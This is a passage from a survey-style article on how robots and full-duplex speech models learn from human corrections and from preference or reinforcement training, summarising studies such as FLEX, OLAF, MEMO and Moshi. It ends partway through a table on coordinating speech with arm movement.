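A study of VLA models suggests how often a correction can fall outside what a system can express. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turned written sentences such as "move down more" into small adjustments of a robot's movements, without any learning. In over 70 per cent of the 133 cases they examined, where one of two models had failed to carry out an instruction in simulation, the robot had the wrong target or no workable plan. Small adjustments can't fix such failures. Moving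 the gripper lower, for example, doesn't make the robot take the other bowl. The exact share depends on the tasks and on the judgement of the one person who sorted the failures.

A more flexible approach is to let the person's sentence change the list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system called FLEX that uses a language model for three kinds of edit:

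- **Add.** The language model checks whether the present features can explain the complaint. If they can't, it names a new one and writes the program code that calculates it.
- **Generalize.** It looks for the purpose behind the complaint and widens features to fit. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" can turn distance from the laptop into distance from all electronic devices.
- **Mask.** It removes features that no longer matter.

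The weights still come from demonstrations. The sentence determines only which features the reward contains.

Generalizing matters because a robot can behave correctly for the wrong reason. In one of the paper's examples, a phone lies next to a laptop, and a robot that avoids the laptop also avoids the phone, so the owner has no reason to object. The owner sees the mistake only when somebody takes the laptop away and the robot carries coffee over the phone.

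The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives on seven simulated navigation problems, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (best possible). FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00, and one that started with a long list of features and could only remove them scored between 0.43 and 1.00. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list in a single request produced scores between 0.64 and 0.99, so dividing the work into three steps made the results more reliable.

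Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then typed corrections for a simulated arm that carried coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. They gave five corrections to each of three systems, and the robot updated its reward after each one. Compared with the system that only added features, FLEX received significantly higher ratings for task performance, understanding what they wanted, and leaving other behaviour intact. The differences in ease of use were not significant. FLEX again learned the intended reward when the researchers later combined the typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a physical arm, but none of the participants taught a physical robot.

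When the researchers tested each edit separately, adding failed in 8.6 per cent of trials, generalizing in 5.7 per cent and masking in 3.8 per cent. If these errors were independent, about one sentence in six would cause at least one wrong edit. Some of these errors evidently do little harm, since FLEX kept its high scores over sequences of five corrections, but an owner would correct a robot many more times than that.

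The simulated objects also came with written lists of properties, such as "electronic" for the phone, and FLEX could generalize only over those. A robot in a real kitchen would have to recognise the phone and its relevant properties from camera images. FLEX also ignores how strongly a person feels. From "Stay even further away from the laptop", it extracts only that the laptop matters, which it had already learned. Finally, it relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers expect to fail for personal or unusual preferences. Most people want their coffee kept away from their laptop, so the model might misinterpret a correction from an owner who wants it beside the keyboard.

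## How do spoken corrections change what a robot does, now and later?

A person who says "No, the blue one" has told the robot what it should have done, so the robot can learn by treating the correction as an example to imitate, without estimating any reward. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, adjusts the policy π to maximize the average of log π(a|o), where a is the example action and o is what the robot observed at that moment.

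Spoken corrections are hard to train on directly because the robot's policy produces movements, and people rarely describe those as exactly as "turn your elbow four degrees." A system can translate the words into movements before training, or it can train a part of the robot that already works in words.

### Rewriting the last seconds before "stop"

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, used a language model as the translator. Their system, OLAF, works as follows:

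1. The robot attempts a task while a person watches. If the attempt is going wrong, the person presses a stop button and types what the robot should have done, such as moving to its left to reach the tomato sauce.
2. OLAF marks the last stretch before the stop, because people take one or two seconds to notice a mistake and react. It keeps everything before that stretch as a good example.
3. GPT-4 receives the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, the typed correction, and a list of small moves, each in a single direction. It picks the move that best fits the correction.
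4. OLAF adds this move to every action in the marked stretch. If the arm was moving three centimetres forward at each step and GPT-4 picks two centimetres to the left, the rewritten recording shows the arm moving three forward and two left.
5. The policy trains on the rewritten recordings together with the original demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm, with 50 demonstrations per task and 100 further attempts. A computer science student with no robotics experience wrote the corrections, and training took place afterwards. The table gives success rates in per cent:

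| Recordings used for training | Can | Threading | Square nut | Coffee machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.6 | 53.3 | 41.0 | 16.0 | 46.0 |
| Rewritten, GPT-4 sees no correction | 81.3 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 55.4 |
| Rewritten, short correction | 82.6 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 57.4 |
| Rewritten, detailed correction | 84.6 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 51.0 | 63.8 |

About half of the 17.8-point gain didn't depend on the person's words. Given only the positions and the time of the button press, GPT-4 could often work out a better move. A short correction such as "Move closer to the cup" added only 2 points to that, while a detailed one that also gave the direction added more than 8. This is inconvenient because most people would probably give the short version.

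On a physical arm, the person also took over the controls after stopping the robot. OLAF succeeded in 73.5 per cent of trials on one task and 70.6 per cent on another, compared with 35.3 and 52.9 per cent for a weak baseline, a policy that imitated the unchanged recordings, including the mistakes. In simulation, Liu and colleagues also compared OLAF with Sirius, a method that gives less weight to the moments before a takeover and uses no words. Sirius averaged 87.4 per cent, and adding OLAF raised this only to 88.3. Words therefore seem most useful when nobody can take over the controls, as is usual in a kitchen.

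### Correcting the instruction instead of the movement

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) controls a physical two-armed robot with two policies. Every four seconds, a high-level policy uses recent camera images to choose an instruction in words, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns that instruction and the current images into joint movements.

A person can interrupt by saying "stop" into a microphone, followed by a correction such as "move to the left". The correction replaces the high-level policy's instruction, and the low-level policy carries it out immediately. The system also saves the words with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption. Between rounds, it fine-tunes the high-level policy on the saved corrections and the original data, leaving the low-level policy unchanged. In similar situations, the high-level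 policy then produces the instruction that the person previously had to give.

Operators without a background in computer science or robotics supplied the corrections. Each condition had 20 trials:

| Task | Success by stage before corrections | Gain while a person corrects | Gain after fine-tuning, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing one, two and three items into a bag | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
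| Adding one, two and three ingredients to trail mix | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Picking up a plate and sponge, then wiping off sweets | 85%, 60% | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

Before fine-tuning, the high-level policy rarely corrected anything, although its training data contained corrections. Afterwards, it told the robot to open its gripper wider before trying a grasp again, or to wiggle an object that was caught on the bag. The researchers also tested the robot without this ability to react, by replacing the high-level policy with the best fixed sequence of instructions they had seen. Success was up to 30 points lower than with the high-level policy before any corrections.

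The middle column also shows the limit of spoken corrections. A person who watches and corrects the robot is close to an ideal high-level policy, but even with this help the robot packed all three items in at most half of its attempts. Most of the remaining failures come from movements that the low-level policy can't perform well enough, and spoken corrections don't improve those movements.

The low-level policy also had to learn in advance what corrections mean. For the bag task, operators recorded 1,170 demonstrations by remote control while describing their movements aloud. They watched early versions of the robot, noted the corrections they wanted to give, and demonstrated those movements too. The robot can follow an owner's instruction to "wiggle it" only because someone has already demonstrated that movement.

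### Learning from "no", "left a bit" and a wrong correction

Imitation has nothing to copy when a person only says "no". Reinforcement learning can still make the rejected action less likely, but it can't tell which alternative to favour. Suppose the kitchen robot can choose among eight cups. It picks the red one half the time and each of the others 7 per cent of the time. One COACH update with a step size of 1 changes these probabilities as follows:

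| Remark | Red cup | Blue cup | Each other cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 7% | 7% |
| "No", after the robot reaches for red | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| "The blue one", treated as an example | 34% | 20% | 8% |

The example lowers the probability of the red cup about as much as the "no" does, and it also raises the probability of the correct cup.

A system that learns by imitation can still use yes-or-no judgements to choose what to copy. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 instead of people to judge which steps of an attempt were productive, then trained a smaller model to make the same judgements. The policy imitated only its own productive steps. In three simulated environments, one round of this training in unfamiliar settings raised task completion by 3.5 to 12 per cent. The method discards every "no", and discarding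 them slowed learning in Suhr and Artzi's card game. It also can't help a robot that never does anything right.

"Left a bit" gives a direction and a rough distance, and reducing it to a reward of −1 discards both. OLAF keeps the direction but uses a fixed step size. The robot in *Yell At Your Robot* relies on what its low-level policy learned from demonstrations about how far operators move when they give such instructions.

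A wrong correction is riskier for a robot that learns by imitation than for one that learns by reinforcement. If the owner faces the robot and says "left" but means their own left, the robot may learn to reach to the wrong side, and nothing in behaviour cloning would contradict the example. In reinforcement learning, the robot could try the wrong side, miss the cup and receive less reward. In Cruz's table-wiping experiment, wrong spoken instructions did little damage because a programmed reward still reflected how each action turned out. The robot loses this protection if its only reward is the approval of the person who made the mistake. An imitating robot needs a separate check, such as learning only from corrections that led to success.

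### Lessons that last as long as the conversation

The quickest way to use a correction is to keep it in the conversation, where a language model can apply it without changing its weights. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes how 35 people without technical training taught robots, most of them simulated, this way by typed chat. After each message, Google's language model PaLM 2 wrote code that defined a reward, and a planner searched for movements that scored well on it. The person watched the result and typed a correction, up to seven times, then marked the task as a success or failure at the end of the chat.

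The model retains what it learns from corrections only until the chat ends, so the researchers also used Language Model Predictive Control (LMPC) to try to make it easier to teach. They fine-tuned the model on 299 successful chats and automatically reworded versions of them, training it to predict the rest of each chat, including what the person would type next. When someone gave a new instruction, the model generated eight possible continuations and chose the one that reached success in the fewest turns. It sent the robot the first piece of code from that continuation, then repeated the process after the person replied.

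The researchers compared it with the original model, with a model that retrieved similar past chats, and with a version fine-tuned to produce the final code immediately. People didn't know which model they were teaching. The results on 27 tasks that were not in the training data were:

| Model | Success | Success on the first attempt | Success after corrections | Share of failed first attempts rescued |
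|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 27% |
| With retrieved chats | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 33% |
| Trained to produce final code | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 31% |
| LMPC | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 48% |

Learning to predict the whole chat seems to teach the model how to respond to corrections, while learning only the final answers mainly improves its first attempt. The benefit also extended to two robots not in the training data. On physical robots, which supplied no training data, average success over eight tasks rose from 53.8 to 75 per cent, though each task had only four or five trials.

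LMPC improves how the robot learns within a conversation, but it doesn't reliably store a particular owner's wishes. After a second round of fine-tuning on chats with the improved model, success on the unseen tasks was 1.9 points lower. Liang and colleagues suspect that the new chats were too few or too similar to the old ones.

### Notes, and how the robot finds them

A robot can keep a lesson beyond the conversation by saving it as a sentence or program code and retrieving it later. *ProVox* (2025) describes how an earlier system, Vocal Sandbox, stores code. When a person asks a robot to pack an object and explains the steps, a language model turns the explanation into a function called pack and adds it to the robot's list of commands. The person can then use it for the rest of the interaction.

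*MEMO*, a system from 2026, keeps both sentences and code. Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, asked 20 people to watch a simulated arm attempt 20 tasks and explain its mistakes in their own words. A language model rephrased each correction, and the robot tried the step again with the new note available. MEMO files a note under the action and the objects involved, and scores its relevance to a new step like this:

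relevance = (λ₁ × similarity of actions + λ₂ × similarity of objects) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

Suppose the kitchen robot is about to carry coffee. Using made-up similarity scores, a note about carrying soup scores 1 for the action and 0.4 for the object, while a note about stirring coffee scores 0.4 and 1. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, both notes have a relevance of 0.7. If λ₁ is twice λ₂, carrying soup gets 0.8 and stirring coffee gets 0.6, so the robot retrieves the advice to keep the soup level.

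As the collection grows, notes start to repeat or contradict each other, so between sessions MEMO groups related notes and has a language model condense them. It also saves code from successful attempts and removes notes that conflict with that code. This helps protect against wrong corrections, but it could also remove a valid preference. If the robot has successfully delivered coffee in the red cup, a note asking for the blue one may look like a contradiction.

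On five new simulated tasks, MEMO succeeded 78 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent without the condensing step. When pouring from a can, it succeeded 100 per cent of the time with condensing but only 40 per cent without it, because the uncondensed collection kept returning irrelevant notes. The paper gives two different success rates, 28 and 40 per cent, for a rival method that stored the same corrections as separate notes.

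The researchers then used the notes from simulation on a physical arm, where people could give up to five more corrections per attempt. MEMO succeeded in 88 per cent of trials with an average of 1.5 corrections, compared with 84 per cent and 2.2 corrections for the version without condensing, and 60 per cent and 2.8 corrections for the rival method. MEMO and the version without condensing had 25 trials each, so their success rates differ by a single trial. The physical test therefore supports keeping notes more than condensing them.

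### New skills without losing old ones

Notes can only change how a robot uses the skills it already has. Learning a new movement usually requires changing the model's weights, which can damage earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, training on examples of buttering bread adjusts the same weights that the robot uses for pouring, and nothing in those examples shows whether it can still pour. OLAF and *Yell At Your Robot* guard against forgetting by mixing the original data into later training.

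Gu, Kondepudi and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Robot Skill and Task Learning via Dialogue*, gave each skill a small module of its own, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If W is a table of weights in the main network, the skill's module adds the product of two much thinner tables, so the robot computes with

W + BA

For example, a table of 512 by 512 weights has 262,144 numbers. If B is 512 by 8 and A is 8 by 512, the module has only 8,192, or about 3 per cent as many. When the robot learns a new skill, training changes only that skill's B and A, so the main network and the other modules stay the same.

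In one simulated test, the researchers trained an ordinary network on a set of skills and then on new ones. It performed the new skills successfully 62 per cent of the time, but the old ones only 9 per cent. ACT-LoRA, a network with modules, scored 54 per cent on the new skills and 61 per cent on the old ones. In another set of tasks, the ordinary network lost the old skills almost completely. However, with only five demonstrations in the first test, the ordinary network learned the new skills better than ACT-LoRA, scoring 95 per cent against 78, because it could adjust all its weights.

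The team also tried ACT-LoRA on a physical robot that made sandwiches with 16 people. A language model turned their spoken requests into steps. If the robot had no skill whose description closely matched a step, it said so and asked for a demonstration. The person then guided the arm a few times with a hand-held controller. The robot trained for more than five hours before the person returned, at least a day later. It performed the new skill in all 16 second sessions and its old skills in 44 of 48 attempts.

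The robot learned from conversation which skill it was missing, but it learned the movement from demonstrations. The skills also have separate modules, so what the robot learns about one does not carry over to another. A correction that improves how it pours pepper does not change how it pours salt, whereas MEMO would try to turn the correction into advice for both.

### "Not today" and "never"

Owners sometimes want a robot to forget a correction. "Not the blue one today" may mean that the blue cup is in the dishwasher, and by tomorrow the robot should ignore the instruction. "Never put that cup in the microwave" must still apply after every later conversation and software update. Both sentences reject an action, so a method that extracts only the rejection will store them the same way.

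A correction like "not today" belongs in the conversation's context, if that context lasts all day. Training the main weights on it is a mistake. If a robot imitates thirty mornings of cup deliveries, and on one of them the owner asked for something other than the blue cup, it learns to bring another cup about one morning in thirty, without learning the reason for the exception.

Changing the robot's weights is also a poor way to enforce "never", because training makes an action less likely without ruling it out. A written rule that the robot checks before every action would be safer, though someone must decide who may set such rules. Notes could handle both temporary and permanent corrections if each note recorded how long it applies. MEMO's notes have keys for the action and the objects, but not for duration. Its condensing step could make this problem worse, because it is meant to turn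 remarks about one occasion into general advice.

### What one sentence can fix in a VLA model

Owners of robots that run on large VLA models usually can't retrain them, so it matters how a correction can change what the robot does while the model's weights stay fixed. Kwon and colleagues used a language model to extract a direction, one of three sizes, and a time window from written corrections such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". Their system made that small adjustment only during the window and left the rest of the attempt to the VLA model.

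They sorted the failures of two VLA models into four kinds:

- In about half, the model misunderstood the task. When asked for the middle bowl in a row, for example, it took the one in the middle of the camera image.
- In almost a quarter, it went for the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk.
- In a similar share, it went for the right object but moved too far, or not far enough.
- In the remaining 5 to 7 per cent, it completed the first part of the task and abandoned the second.

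An added movement will probably fix only errors of distance or force. In tests on a physical arm, the researchers moved the robot's base, which made the arm miss objects it had been able to grasp. Giving one corrective sentence for each run of ten trials raised success from 10 to 30 out of 30 in two conditions with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. The robot failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction. The researchers wrote the sentences themselves, so ordinary users might do worse.

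Repeating a correction can also break attempts that would have succeeded. If p is the usual failure rate, ρ the share of failures the correction rescues, and β the share of successes it ruins, then

change in success rate = p × ρ − (1 − p) × β

In a simulated task with a mug and a microwave, the model failed in 9 of 50 attempts. The correction turned 5 of these failures into successes, but it also turned 8 of the 41 successes into failures, so the success rate fell from 82% to 76%. A robot that automatically repeated its owner's advice would have become worse at the task, even though the advice was right for the attempt the owner saw.

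Rewording the instruction can address a different set of failures, but two phrasings that mean the same to a person can make a VLA model behave very differently. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a second model to find wording that works. This model learned first from captions of robot videos, then by trying 16 variations of each sequence of instructions and keeping the most successful one. During a task, it uses camera images to keep updating the instruction. When a person took a green block out of its bin halfway through a task, the VLA model alone put the block in the wrong bin. When the second model supplied a new instruction, the VLA model put the block back in the right bin.

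This approach raised one VLA model's success rate at sorting cubes with a physical arm from 40 to 77 per cent. With another VLA model in simulation, learning what to say from 10 successful recordings per task worked at least as well as retraining the model itself on 50.

Rewording an instruction can also lower the robot's chance of success, so the system keeps the original unless the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold. Jeong and colleagues set the threshold above 90 per cent of the predictions for test cases in which rewording had lowered success. When the system instead reworded whenever it predicted no loss, it did so in 39 per cent of harmful cases in simulation and 61 per cent on the physical arm. The threshold reduced these shares to 9 and 2 per cent. This protection holds only if new situations resemble the test cases.

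No user spoke to the robot in these experiments. A similar model could still turn an owner's "No, the other one" into wording that the VLA model follows reliably. The wording that worked could then go into the robot's notes.

Companies are also training VLA models to take corrections directly. Kwon and colleagues describe π0.7, which Physical Intelligence presented in 2026, as a model trained to follow coaching in words. They note that corrections to models of this kind can change the robot's target or plan, which an added movement cannot. People can redirect Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models during a task, and the company has also studied how to learn from corrections afterwards. Its LMPC method used people's typed corrections to update a language model's weights, but with recruited users and simulated robots.

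The ceiling from *Yell At Your Robot* is probably the more immediate limit for home robots such as 1X's Neo, which could not yet do everyday chores reliably on its own in mid-2026. Its owner can explain how to hold a cup, but the explanation helps only if the robot has a grip that works. General-purpose language models don't yet fill this gap. In tests that Kwon and colleagues cite, GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and often understood the task, but still misjudged how high to lift an object or when to correct a movement.

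## How has preference training been adapted to live speech?

A robot that learns from conversation can also get better at conversation itself, including when to speak and when to stop. Text has a clear boundary between prompt and answer, but live speech does not. Suppose the kitchen robot is saying, "I'll bring you the red cup from the top shelf," when its owner starts to speak. The robot should carry on if the owner says "mm-hm" but stop if the owner says "the blue one". Both remarks overlap the robot's own speech, and it has to react before it has heard much of either.

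Pauses are ambiguous too. In an example from *Instruct-FD* (2026), a user wondered aloud whether to take an extra long-haul route. The speech model had been told to stay silent while the user was thinking, but it began to reply 0.24 seconds after the user's last word. A reply like this can look sensible in a transcript because the mistake is in the timing. Transcripts also leave out tone of voice.

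### Moshi's three streams

The model in that example was Moshi, which the Paris lab Kyutai introduced in 2024. It is a full-duplex speech model, so it listens and speaks at the same time. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, describe how it divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds. Each frame contains:

- eight tokens for the user's sound, which Moshi receives;
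- eight tokens for Moshi's own sound, each adding detail to the ones before;
- one text token, which is either part of a word Moshi is saying or padding.

Moshi generates its own sound and text in every frame, even when silent, so it doesn't need a separate component to detect when the user has finished speaking. The text stream guides what Moshi says and largely controls when it speaks. In ten seconds, Moshi produces 125 text tokens and 1,000 sound tokens.

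### Preference pairs from live conversations

Wu and colleagues trained Moshi on preference pairs that they made from real conversations:

1. **Collect.** They let a large number of people talk freely with Moshi. A speech recogniser transcribed the conversations and recorded the time of every word. The researchers then discarded the users' audio for privacy.
2. **Find bad replies.** A language model, Mistral Large 2, scored each of Moshi's replies for helpfulness, safety, accuracy, following instructions, tone, interrupting the user and failing to answer. Because language models are unreliable with timestamps, a program also checked for timing errors.
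3. **Write better ones.** If the content was bad, the language model revised or replaced the reply. If Moshi had interrupted, the better version started after the user had finished. If Moshi had stayed silent for too long, the better version answered in time.
4. **Recreate the sound.** A speech synthesiser spoke the user's words at their original times, and the new replies in Moshi's voice.

Suppose the owner asks, "Can you bring me a cup... the blue one?" and the robot says "Which cup?" during the pause. In a timing pair, this interruption is the rejected version, and a reply after "the blue one" is the preferred version. Creating the preferred version doesn't require repeating the conversation, but the pair can't show how the owner would have responded to the better reply.

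This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) rather than RLHF, because a model supplied the judgements. Wu and colleagues point out that users often reveal their satisfaction or annoyance, but told the language model to judge each reply in light of the turns before it. The instructions didn't ask it to consider what the user said next, such as "No, the blue one". People's live speech therefore supplied the situations and exposed Moshi's mistakes, but the feedback used for training came from Mistral. The recreated audio also lacked the users' voices and most of their tone.

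The collection contained 154,301 pairs with different contexts. Only the timing was wrong in 57 per cent of them, only the content in 20 per cent, and both in the other 23 per cent.

### Why Wu and colleagues trained only the text

The researchers used DPO, which needs the probability of each reply, and Moshi's replies consist of text and sound. Using both made training unstable, so Wu and colleagues used only the text tokens, T:

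loss = −log σ((β/n_A) log[π(T_A)/π₀(T_A)] − (β/n_B) log[π(T_B)/π₀(T_B)])

Here A is the preferred reply, and all the probabilities depend on the conversation so far and the sound of both speakers. Dividing by the lengths, n_A and n_B, keeps a reply from having a bigger effect just because it has more tokens. The table gives average scores on three sets of spoken questions and two safety tests:

| Training | Question answering | Safety |
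|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 70.9 |
| DPO on text | 39.2 | 77.8 |
| DPO on text and sound, combined | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| DPO on text, imitation of the preferred sound | 34.3 | 78.3 |

Moshi did worse when the DPO loss included sound than it did without preference training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the preferred replies had better content and timing but not necessarily better sound. Training on the sound tokens may therefore have led Moshi to copy arbitrary details of the synthetic speech. Training on text alone can still improve timing, because the text stream includes the padding.

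Pairs that differed only in content raised question answering to 36.7 and lowered safety to 67.7. Pairs in which Moshi had wrongly stayed silent raised the two scores to 39.4 and 77.2. These count as timing pairs, but Moshi also learns content from them, since the preferred version is a suitable answer and the rejected one is silence. They also made Moshi much more talkative, raising the number of words it produced before reaching 20 padding tokens from 20.8 to 88.5. Wu and colleagues included fewer of them in their final selection of 93,490 pairs, but the word count still rose to 51.4, about two and a half times the original, so the owner of a kitchen robot would have to listen for longer or interrupt.

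For the human evaluation, recruited speakers talked with Moshi before and after training, for 30 seconds to just over two minutes. Other people then rated transcripts of 99 conversations with each version. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained version scored higher for coherence, engagement and relevance. In longer conversations it was still rated more engaging, but the other results were mixed, possibly because the training pairs mostly corrected the first bad reply in a conversation. Ratings based on transcripts are also weak evidence of whether Moshi sounded natural.

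Training took place on stored data after the conversations, so Moshi couldn't learn from a user while talking with them. Wu and colleagues suggest that online learning could adapt a model's response times to each user.

### Separate lessons for content and sound

The quality of a spoken reply depends on how it sounds as well as on its words. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, made 165,700 preference pairs with four separate aims, using recorded telephone conversations and replies generated by a speech model. They used a language model to judge the meaning of the replies, and other programs to judge how natural and intelligible they sounded and how closely their emotion matched that of the person who had replied in the recording. For the three judgements about sound, both replies in a pair contained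 the same words, so any difference came from the voice.

Arora and colleagues applied these pairs to a duplex model that produces its replies in short blocks. A judgement covers a whole reply, so training adds up the log-probabilities of all its blocks:

log π(reply) = Σ log π(block | everything before it)

If the robot says, "The blue cup is in the dishwasher," and only the last word is wrong, training makes every block of the reply less likely. Without a better version for comparison, there is no way to identify which block caused the problem. Training for one of the four aims mainly improved that aim, while combining them improved both meaning and naturalness. None of the aims concerned timing.

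Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, took a different approach and restricted preference training to the text. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model produces several replies to the same input and a judge scores each one. A reply's advantage is

A = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Meanwhile, ordinary imitation of good examples keeps the sound stable:

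loss = (1 − λ) × imitation loss on text and sound + λ × GRPO loss on text

The weight λ depends on whether the scores are informative. Suppose four replies score 1, 1, 5 and 5 out of 5. The scores differ clearly and at least one reply is good, so λ can approach its maximum of 0.8. If the scores are 3, 3, 4 and 4, λ is at most 0.05 and the model learns almost entirely by imitation. λ also changes gradually from step to step.

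Chen and colleagues trained and tested two speech models, using spoken instructions rather than live conversations for training. For one model, DPO on all tokens lowered the average score for expressive speech from 2.55 to 1.22 out of 5, while the new method raised it to 2.91. In a blind comparison, people preferred the new method's replies in 69 per cent of cases and the original model's in 18 per cent. DPO on all tokens failed partly because a single judgement has to guide many sound tokens. Automatic judges agreed with people less about sound than about content, so a robot that uses its owner's tone of voice as a reward may misjudge it.

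### Rewarding good timing

Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, trained Moshi with GRPO on short clips of recorded conversations between people. A clip can be played to the model again and again, which provides many responses to the same situation. The reward depended on the situation:

- When the user paused in the middle of an utterance, the model earned its reward by staying silent.
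- When the user finished, a quicker response earned more.
- While the user was talking, the model earned a reward for brief acknowledgements, or backchannels, close to where the human listener had made them.
- When the user interrupted, a quicker response after the interruption earned more.

A language model also judged the content of the responses in the second and fourth situations. No user gave feedback, and the recorded speaker couldn't react to anything Moshi said.

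Ohashi and colleagues reported improvements in all four situations. Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HiPLEX*, then tested the released model on the same benchmark and got different results:

| Measure | Ohashi and colleagues: before → after | Jung and colleagues: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke at length during a natural pause | 53% → 46% | 58% → 60% |
| Spoke at length when only a backchannel was due | 26% → 15% | 47% → 26% |
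| Responded when the user had finished | 74% → 96% | 39% → 99% |
| Delay after an interruption | 1.38 s → 0.41 s | 0.85 s → 0.53 s |

Training still made Moshi much more responsive in the second test, but no better at respecting pauses. It spoke at length during every synthetic pause, up from 42 per cent before training. Ohashi and colleagues added silence at the beginning of their test so that Moshi could finish its greeting, but Jung and colleagues didn't, which may account for some of the difference in results.

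Jung and colleagues also found that rewarding timing can damage content. Their method splits Moshi's choice in each frame into whether to produce a word and which word. With timing rewards alone, the quality of its responses to interruptions fell from 3.8 to 2.3 out of 5. With a separate content reward for the choice of words, quality rose to 4.1. Ordinary GRPO didn't cause such a fall even without the content reward, so the damage depends on the training method.

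Timing rewards also have a credit assignment problem. If the robot answers two seconds late, penalising the answer would teach it to say nothing. Jung and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the frames in which the model was waiting. When they assigned credit to random frames instead, the model responded to only 7 per cent of completed turns. PersonaPlex, a model built on Moshi, also became nearly silent during training until they gave more weight to the rewards for speaking. Encouraging a model to speak can also make it talk too much. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (2026), setting PersonaPlex to make as many acknowledgements as possible raised the share of natural pauses during which it spoke at length from 44 to 77 per cent.

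### Telling "mm-hm" from "the blue one"

None of Ohashi and colleagues' four rewards covers what the model should do if the user says "mm-hm" while the model is talking. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, tested this by playing recorded interruptions and acknowledgements while models answered a question. A model should stop within two seconds of an interruption and keep talking through an acknowledgement. The Moshi and PersonaPlex models that Ohashi and colleagues trained were no better than the originals at telling the two apart.

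Hu and colleagues then trained four other models with GRPO, using a reward for this exact choice. Two of them show what can happen:

| Model | Training | Stopped for interruptions | Stopped for acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayLing-Duplex | None | 76% | 80% |
| | GRPO | 5% | 5% |
| | Window likelihood | 96% | 22% |
| Lychee-FD | None | 85% | 51% |
| | GRPO | 61% | 0.3% |
| | Window likelihood | 96% | 13% |

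After GRPO training, BayLing-Duplex kept talking whatever the user said. Lychee-FD learned to distinguish interruptions from other remarks, but it also ignored more interruptions.

One cause is that GRPO learns only from differences between attempts in the same group. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of stopping when interrupted, all 16 attempts fail in about 72 per cent of groups. Their advantages are then all zero, so the model learns nothing from one of its worst mistakes.

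Window likelihood, Hu and colleagues' alternative, calculates the chance of stopping instead of estimating it from repeated attempts. If the model makes several decisions in the two-second window, with stopping probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that it stops at some point is

S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...

The loss is −log S for an interruption and −log(1 − S) for an acknowledgement, where S is the chance of stopping at any of the decisions. With three decisions and a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each, S is 27 per cent. If the owner said "the blue one", the loss is 1.31, and training raises all three probabilities. If the owner said "mm-hm", the loss is 0.32, so the model learns less from this remark, which it already handles better.

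The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because Hu and colleagues trained each model only once with ordinary GRPO and reused settings from window likelihood. Reinforcement learning also reduced both errors in *SteerDuplex* (2026), raising correct responses to interruptions from 72.5 to 82.5 per cent and the share of acknowledgements during which the model kept talking from 71.4 to 80.6 per cent.

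Some household speech isn't meant for the robot. *AdaptDuplex* (Zhou, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that makes each decision to listen or speak with an explicit token. When a user spoke to somebody else, the model averaged only 0.37 out of 1 for correct behavior, and GRPO raised this to 0.44. The explicit tokens also let a designer make speaking more or less likely without retraining. Halving the odds of speaking made an earlier version handle acknowledgements and side conversations better, but it responded to fewer interruptions. A robot could use such a setting to accommodate an owner who often says "Let me finish."

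### Adding actions to the conversation

A robot also has to act while it talks. *DuplexSLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds an action channel to a full-duplex speech model. Every 160 milliseconds, the model receives the user's audio and produces its own speech, along with up to ten text tokens on the action channel. These tokens can contain a short plan, a label such as "interrupt", or a command to a device. If a driver asks for music while the model is explaining something, the model can start the music without pausing.

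The model issued the right commands in 86 per cent of test cases, after an average of 0.64 seconds. A conventional system that transcribed the speech and passed it to a language model was right in 91 per cent of cases but took 2.77 seconds. When one request contained several commands, the model was right in 75 per cent of cases and the conventional system in 89 per cent. Zhang and colleagues trained the model by imitation rather than on preferences, and its actions were commands for cars and smart homes, such as changing the temperature.

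Moving an arm would take up much more of this channel's capacity. If each movement step needed seven numbers, at one token each, the channel could carry about six steps a second and little else. New commands also have to wait until the model has finished writing earlier ones. That delay is acceptable for music, but a robot should never have to finish writing a command before responding to "stop".

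### Coordinating speech with movement

Full-duplex models learn whether to keep talking or stop. A robot has to make that choice for its voice and its arm separately. Suppose the kitchen robot is talking while it reaches for the red cup:

| The owner says | Voice | Arm |
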